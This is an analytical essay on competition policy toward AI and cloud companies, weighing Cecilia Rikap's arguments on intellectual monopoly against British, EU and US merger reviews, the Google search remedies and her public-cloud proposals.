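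In reviewing Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, the CMA addressed the usual merger question of whether customers would lose a useful competitor. It considered two possible harms from losing Inflection as a rival, one in chatbots and one in the underlying models. Rikap would also ask what Microsoft gained by adding another expert team to those it already had. Her question is reasonable, but it has no obvious limit, since every good hire adds to a company's knowledge. Blocking the deal might not have kept the team together either, as the CMA expected Inflection to have serious difficulty winning customers.

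### The European Union

European Union merger law sets a higher threshold than Britain's. The European Commission can review a deal only if it gives one company lasting, decisive influence over another. The Commission looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and in June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired such control. The Commission therefore had no power to review the partnership under merger law.

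The Commission thought the Inflection hiring deal was a merger, but Inflection's European sales were too small for an ordinary review. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case anyway, but withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Brazil's competition authority has ordered a review of the deal.

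### The American inquiry

The United States began with a study. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers several of Rikap's channels of control.

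| Rikap's channel | What FTC staff found |
|---|---|
| Investment | Large stakes and shares of revenue, and in some deals rights to be consulted or to hear of major decisions early |
| Cloud services | Duties to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, some of them exclusive |
| Data and knowledge | Access to models, development methods and confidential sales figures |
| Researchers | Exchanges of engineers between the companies, but nothing on universities |
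| Open source | Not studied |

Some of these terms do more than make the developer dependent on the cloud company. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers. The cloud company had control in the strict sense over one part of the developer's business, because its contract restricted how the developer could release models.

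The internal documents also support Rikap's view that these companies invest to learn. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one company planned to train its models on its partner's output. Another respondent described exchanged staff as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

In return, the developers got discounts on computing, some much larger than certain advertised ones, as well as engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Rikap gives these benefits less weight, but they help explain why developers accepted the terms.

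FTC staff were also concerned that a cloud company that owns part of one AI developer might limit the computing it sells to that developer's rivals. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. This shows a shortage, but the staff did not establish that anyone had withheld computing to protect a partner. They made no finding on whether the partnerships broke the law or harmed competition.

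Two of the five commissioners objected to raising these possibilities at all. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publishing the facts but called the section on future risks speculation. Ferguson thought the study could not support broad conclusions because it had covered only three partnerships and taken less than a year. He also wrote that the agency must stop large technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers. President Trump made him chairman three days later. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the staff report's significance as uncertain.

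American law lets agencies challenge a wider range of investments than British law does. The Clayton Act of 1914 covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares that may substantially lessen competition, and it sets no four-month limit. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23 per cent stake in General Motors that it had bought some forty years earlier. Du Pont made paints and fabrics for cars, and the Court held that the stake had helped it win General Motors' business. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer is in a similar position to a supplier with a minority share in a large customer, so the main obstacle to challenging such an investment in the United States is proving harm.

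### Rules on agreements and dominance

By early 2025 the authorities had seen most of the control that Rikap describes, so her criticism that antitrust authorities overlook it no longer holds. It applies better to the years before 2023, and to British and EU rules that left authorities unable to act on what they saw. The remaining dispute is whether these partnerships do enough harm to justify giving authorities wider powers.

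Weil thinks the CMA has already gone too far. Its investigations lasted between two and fifteen months, and in four cases out of five it found that it had no jurisdiction. New developers such as DeepSeek have kept entering the market, which makes it unlikely that one company will take it over. Their entry is good evidence about competition between models, but weaker evidence about computing, where the CMA provisionally found in January 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held strong positions.

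AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) describes the opposite worry, that the largest technology companies will carry their power over into AI. According to the report, many enforcers fear this and feel guilty about having acted too little and too late against these companies. The law article *Antitrust & AI supply chains* explains how power might spread in this way if a few companies came to dominate one layer of the industry, such as computing, and then extended their power into the next. It also lists factors that could prevent this.

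An authority can pursue some of these concerns without merger control, under the rules on restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance, which require no change of control and set no four-month deadline. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, reports that EU officials discussed a case over the exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI. Such a case could target a harmful clause without challenging the investment. The two companies have since dropped most of that exclusivity, so a case would now mainly concern past conduct.

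The rule on dominance is harder to apply, because EU authorities rarely call a company dominant with less than 40 per cent of a market, and Microsoft's share of the cloud market has been well below that. Newer laws avoid this problem by setting rules of conduct for large digital companies in advance. In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry into cloud services recommended that the authority consider Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status", which would bring them under such rules in Britain. That November the European Commission began investigating whether to bring the two companies' cloud services under the EU's equivalent, the Digital Markets Act.

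The British status also brings a duty that partly meets Rikap's demand on corporate venture capital. A company with the status must tell the CMA before its stake in a business active in Britain reaches 15 per cent, if the deal is worth at least £25 million. This would alert the CMA to a large investment in time to review it, but a small early stake could still fall below either threshold.

British merger policy has been moving the other way. In March 2025 the government said it would consult on changing the law to make merger review faster and more predictable, and named the material influence test as a source of uncertainty. Clarifying the test would spare companies some of the long inquiries that Weil complains about, but if the change also narrowed the test, the CMA could lose the power to review deals like Microsoft's 2019 investment, even when it notices them in time.

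## Why Rikap doubts break-ups, and what she proposes instead

When a company has illegally monopolised a market, a court can impose a structural remedy, which changes what the company owns, for example through a forced sale, or a behavioural remedy, which changes only how it acts. Rikap doubts that either would do much to weaken an intellectual monopoly. She explained why in October 2024, two months after Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in the search case.

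### The argument against breaking up Google

Rikap's argument in the Phenomenal World essay begins with natural monopoly. Economists usually define it by cost. If C(q) is the cost of supplying a quantity q, then however two companies divide the market:

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

Water supply is the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes. Rikap applies the idea to quality as well as cost. Google's algorithms learn from every search, so she thinks people get better results from one shared search engine than if they spread their searches over a dozen.

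Rikap therefore argues that more competition would make search worse. She says it would also mainly help Apple and Microsoft, and describes this as "taking from the rich to give it to the other rich". She thinks a forced sale would leave the intellectual monopoly intact, because the separated companies could still share data and research by contract. She says the Chinese companies Alibaba and Ant Group do this despite being legally separate.

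### Does search need a single company?

Evidence from the trial supports Rikap on the value of data. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its American rivals combined. An economist compared 3.7 million different query phrases on Google and Microsoft's Bing, and 93 per cent of them had appeared only on Google. A search engine that has never received a query has no record of which results people found useful.

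The returns to data diminish, although nobody has established where they level off. Google now trains one of its main ranking systems on 13 months of clicks instead of 18, which suggests the older clicks added little. Some of its newer systems need about a billion examples, while older ones used up to a trillion.

The cost of splitting Google depends on how quickly the returns fall. Google has nearly 90 per cent of American searches and Bing 6 per cent, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Suppose, purely for illustration, that quality rises by one point with every tenfold increase in queries:

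Google's lead over Bing: log₁₀(90 ÷ 6) ≈ 1.18 points

Loss from splitting Google into equal halves: log₁₀(90 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.30 points

On this assumption, both halves would still be much better than Bing, and competition between them might make up the loss.

A bigger problem with Rikap's comparison to a utility is that many companies can use the same data at once. A rival could train its search engine on a copy of Google's records, whereas a second water company would need its own pipes. Even if search works best with a single pool of data, several companies could use it.

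Each company would still have to pay to copy and index the web, which is closer to the textbook case. Even so, a start-up called Neeva built its own index and could answer 60 per cent of its queries itself. It closed within four years, partly because it could not get good distribution on browsers and phones. Its failure is better evidence about access to users than about the efficiency of having one search engine.

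Rikap is probably right that Microsoft would gain from a weaker Google, but Apple has no general search engine. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 under their search agreement, and Mehta found that the payments discouraged Apple from building its own. Apple might enter the market if the payments stopped, but it would first lose that income.

Rikap's point that separated companies can still share data by contract is a good reason to write a better break-up order. A court could forbid the companies to exchange particular kinds of data for some years and appoint experts to check that they comply. Alibaba and Ant are a weak precedent, since no competition authority separated them to stop data sharing. They also ended their general data-sharing agreement in 2022 and now agree on data-sharing terms case by case.

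A ban on sharing would not stop each company from collecting outside knowledge. But if two successors to Google wanted the same laboratory's research, they might have to compete for it by offering more money or a share of the patents. Rikap does not discuss this possibility in the essay, though it is one of the better arguments for a break-up, judged by her own concerns.

### The Google search remedies

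Google had paid more than $26 billion a year to make its search engine the default on browsers and phones, under contracts that covered about half of American searches. The government asked for both structural and behavioural remedies. Selling Google's browser, Chrome, would give rivals a new way to reach users, and sharing data would help them build a competitive search engine. The plan also barred Google from releasing another browser without the court's permission.

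The government did not ask to split the search engine itself. One company would still have run Google Search and learned from its queries, so Rikap's argument about quality mostly does not apply to the government's plan.

Mehta announced his decision in September 2025, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

| Remedy | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused |
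| Sale of Android after five years if competition had not recovered | Refused |
| End to exclusive contracts | Ordered, with payments for default placement tied to terms of no more than a year |
| Ban on paying for placement | Refused, but the court may reconsider |
| Sharing data with rivals | Ordered for parts of the search index and some user data, but not advertising data |
| Supplying rivals with search results and text ads | Ordered for five years, largely on ordinary commercial terms |

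The order lasts six years and also covers AI chatbots that answer general questions. Rivals will get a single snapshot of Google's index data to help them start building their own indexes. In the first year they can use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of their queries, and the limit falls after that.

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome because Google also had the best search engine, so he could not attribute enough of its dominance to its illegal contracts. More than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the browser relies on Google for security, storage and updates. A buyer would have had to rebuild those services or keep getting them from Google, which gives some support to Rikap's point that separated companies may stay closely connected.

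The government's economist estimated that selling Chrome would move 7 per cent of the market to rivals, while a ban on payments might move 31 per cent. Mehta thought the larger figure too speculative, and he worried that a ban would hurt phone makers and browser developers. If the estimates are even roughly right, the ban, a behavioural remedy, would have moved more of the market to rivals than the forced sale.

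Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, thought the decision far too weak. In *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* (Open Markets Institute, 2025), he argued that making Google share data and end exclusive contracts did nothing to right its wrongs. He wanted Google to sell Chrome and Android because of its power over every layer of the digital economy, which goes beyond the conduct on trial. In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, Melamed (2025) defends the refusal to order those sales and thinks Mehta mostly fitted the remedy to the offence.

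In *US Big Tech and the US Government*, a report published by Common Wealth in August 2026, Rikap called the remedies "relatively lenient" for a company of Google's size. She objects that the court did not order a sale and opened only some of Google's data, to "a few other intellectual monopolies like Microsoft". Her objection about the sale is hard to reconcile with her earlier view that a sale would leave the intellectual monopoly untouched. Her objection about data is more consistent, because she thinks Google's power comes from its data.

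Microsoft can benefit, but so can much smaller companies. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment in December, Mehta expected Microsoft, OpenAI and the small search company DuckDuckGo to have no trouble renewing their right to the data. He required every recipient to show each year that it still planned to compete.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The government has appealed only the refusal to ban payments, so its appeal cannot lead to a sale of Chrome. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They also disagree about how to carry out the order, and Google complains that the enforcers want more than the court intended, according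 to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

A federal judge in Virginia has also refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, and ordered the company to open up the technology instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies. For now, the courts will not order the remedy that Rikap argues against.

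### Start-ups and the cloud giants

Rikap's second argument concerns competition in AI. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed public supercomputers for start-ups and grants to encourage the use of AI. In *Europe Needs an EC-Led AI Plan for the People and the Planet*, Rikap predicted that the plan would help the companies it was meant to challenge.

She describes AI as an industry with a stable core, the cloud giants, and a turbulent periphery of start-ups that compete to build models and applications. A European start-up might train its model on a public supercomputer, but it would still have to sell on the cloud giants' marketplaces, because that is where the customers are. The more start-ups compete, the more products those marketplaces can offer, and the cloud giants earn money whichever start-up wins.

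Large European companies may not help much either. Google listed 80 strategic partners in Europe, including Renault, and Rikap doubts that they would break their agreements with Google for a grant. By February 2024, 59 per cent of the companies that the German software company SAP had backed with venture capital were American, and only 11 per cent were German.

The Dutch research group SOMO found a similar pattern among 12 leading AI start-ups in *The real winners of the AI Race* (Euronews, 2025). Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing, and nine sold their models through those companies. But 11 used Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia belongs in the core at least as much as the cloud companies do. Start-ups that sell through a cloud company may also sell elsewhere, as Anthropic does.

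*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives a more favourable account of the AI sector, describing it as competitive, with many models, frequent innovation and falling barriers to entry, partly because new developers can build on open models. Rikap could accept all of this, since she expects strong competition in the periphery. But her argument would be wrong if that competition began to threaten the core.

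OpenAI is the best example of such a threat. Rikap wrote in 2024 that it would not aim to displace the giants, because it would be too busy staying ahead in its own part of the industry. A year later, Mehta included AI chatbots in the search remedies because they could threaten Google's main business. Google still dominates search, but OpenAI has expanded beyond the part of the industry where Rikap expected it to stay.

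### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that cost users over 90 per cent less than OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Investors wondered whether the cloud giants still needed to spend so much on data centres. Rikap replied that June with a briefing called *Heads I Win, Tails I Win*. According to the summary on Common Wealth's *AI & Tech* page, the briefing argues that competition in AI favours the American companies that dominate the cloud.

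Amazon, Microsoft and Google did quickly offer R1 on their clouds, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports. *DeepSeek's R1 Launch Shows There Are No Moats Among Large Language Models*, by Morningstar's investment researchers, reaches much the same conclusion as Rikap. It argues that models and computing are complements, like printers and ink, so cheaper models should increase demand for the cloud.

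That depends on how much demand grows. If a new model needs only a tenth of the computing for each answer, customers must ask for ten times as many answers for the cloud company to rent out as much computing as before. They must also choose one of the three American clouds. Fudzilla's *China uses cut-price AI to break the US tech chokehold* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the oil company Saudi Aramco had installed DeepSeek in its own main data centre.

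In *Challenging US Dominance*, Bômont and Rühlig (2025) treat DeepSeek as part of a shift towards more varied AI development. Their view and Rikap's can both be right, because a country may gain a choice of models while most of its companies still rent computing power from the same suppliers.

Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has revived the question. Shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft fell after the launch, although Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* called the fall misplaced. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office server has. Most customers will have to rent computing power, which supports Rikap's argument, but they could rent it from a Chinese or European company. The best test of her argument would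 be data on where customers run these models.

Rikap does not want governments to rely on Chinese competition. In the 2026 report she argues that China's technology companies have much the same relationship with their government as American ones do with theirs, so other countries would only be choosing whom to depend on.

### Her proposals

In 2024, Rikap wanted states to regulate Google as a private utility and wanted Europe to build a public cloud. By 2026, she put more weight on leaving the cloud giants' systems altogether.

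| Date | Proposal | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Companies that use public data must open their own data to public research | Lawmakers, though a court can order narrower sharing after a violation |
| 2024 | Maximum prices for search ads and limits on ad space | Lawmakers or a utility regulator; Rikap also wants an international agreement |
| 2024 | A tax on data in each country | National lawmakers |
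| 2024 | A European public cloud and publicly governed AI models, under an independent institution | EU lawmakers, with public money |
| 2026 | A coordinated tax on data extraction and on data centres' use of electricity and water | National lawmakers, under an international agreement |
| 2026 | Public purchasing that puts public value before efficiency | Governments, within procurement and trade rules |
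| 2026 | A consortium of state-owned telecoms and software companies | The governments that own them |
| 2026 | A moratorium on new private hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud companies use | Lawmakers or planning authorities |
| 2026 | A democratic agency to set priorities for digital research | Lawmakers, or a treaty if several countries share it |

An antitrust authority could carry out very little of this. It can seek access to data when a company has broken the law, but it cannot levy a tax or build cloud infrastructure.

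Rikap's case for capping ad prices relies on the claim that Google charges each advertiser the most that advertiser would pay. Economists call such a company a perfectly discriminating monopolist. But the court found that Google had profitably raised prices, often by 5 to 15 per cent at a time, which it could not have done if advertisers were already paying their limit. Google clearly has power over prices, but less than Rikap claims.

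A cap on ad prices would help advertisers before it helped users. If Google sells 100 ads at $1 each and a regulator caps the price at 80 cents, Google has to sell 125 to earn the same amount. Rikap's price cap therefore also needs her limit on ad space. Neither measure would directly reduce the data Google collects.

Her 2024 data tax could take into account how many people in a country are online and for how long. This would be harder for a company to avoid than a tax on profits, which it can move abroad. But an hour online brings in much less advertising money in a poor country than in a rich one, so the rate would have to vary. She gives no rate for this tax or the 2026 one.

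The moratorium on new private data centres could backfire, because it would make existing ones more valuable, and the cloud giants own many of those. Smaller cloud companies would also lose their chance to expand. Rikap's proposal would need to exempt them, or public capacity would have to be ready before the moratorium began.

### Cost, state capacity and American retaliation

Building an alternative would be expensive. The Commission's plan came to €3.8 billion by 2027, and Rikap notes that Microsoft had promised $4.7 billion for Italy alone over two years. Jacobin's review of her book concedes that most companies, and even states, that tried to bypass the cloud giants gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind. Whyman (2025) warns that government controls meant to secure a "sovereign" cloud raise costs, slow growth and reduce innovation.

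Rikap's answer is to start small, with a public cloud that could first serve one part of the public administration. Government purchasing would provide steady demand, and the new tax would help pay for it. She also accepts that public goals may come at the expense of efficiency. This makes the first stage believable, since an archive or a tax office does not need the most advanced AI. It is much less clear how such a service would grow into a replacement for Amazon's cloud.

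Governments could also buy the wrong equipment. Public computing designed for training large models may be partly wasted as demand shifts toward running them, according to a Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung paper on European cloud companies. Rikap's plan is better than the Commission's in this respect, because her public cloud would also be a place to sell and use software.

Staff would be harder to find. Rikap writes that the most talented AI researchers already work for the large technology companies or their satellites and will not leave in large numbers for a European grant. She calls for a strategy to bring them back, but does not say what it would offer them. State telecoms companies know how to run networks, but few have built anything like a modern cloud.

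Public ownership also risks political capture. Rikap wants unions, civil society groups and experts to help govern the new system, and her 2024 plan called for an institution independent of both companies and individual governments. Yet the state-owned companies she would bring together include ones from Brazil, Uruguay and Vietnam, a one-party state. She lists respect for privacy among the consortium's duties but does not explain who would enforce it against a member government.

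American retaliation is the most immediate obstacle. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. In June 2026 he threatened the European Union with 100 per cent tariffs if it agreed on a common digital tax. In 2024 Rikap already expected American opposition, and she argues that like-minded governments should respond by acting together.

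She also thinks continued dependence is harmful. She gives the example of Microsoft, which suspended an email account belonging to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court after an American order against the court. Microsoft has denied that it stopped serving the court itself. The case is still better evidence of coercion than anything in her earlier essays, although a government applied the pressure and Microsoft complied.

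Acting together would make it harder for Washington to single out one country, but Trump made his 2026 threat against the EU, a bloc of 27 countries. EU tax laws normally need every member's consent, so one government that feared for its exports could block a common tax. A smaller group could go ahead, but it would raise less money and have less bargaining power in any trade dispute.
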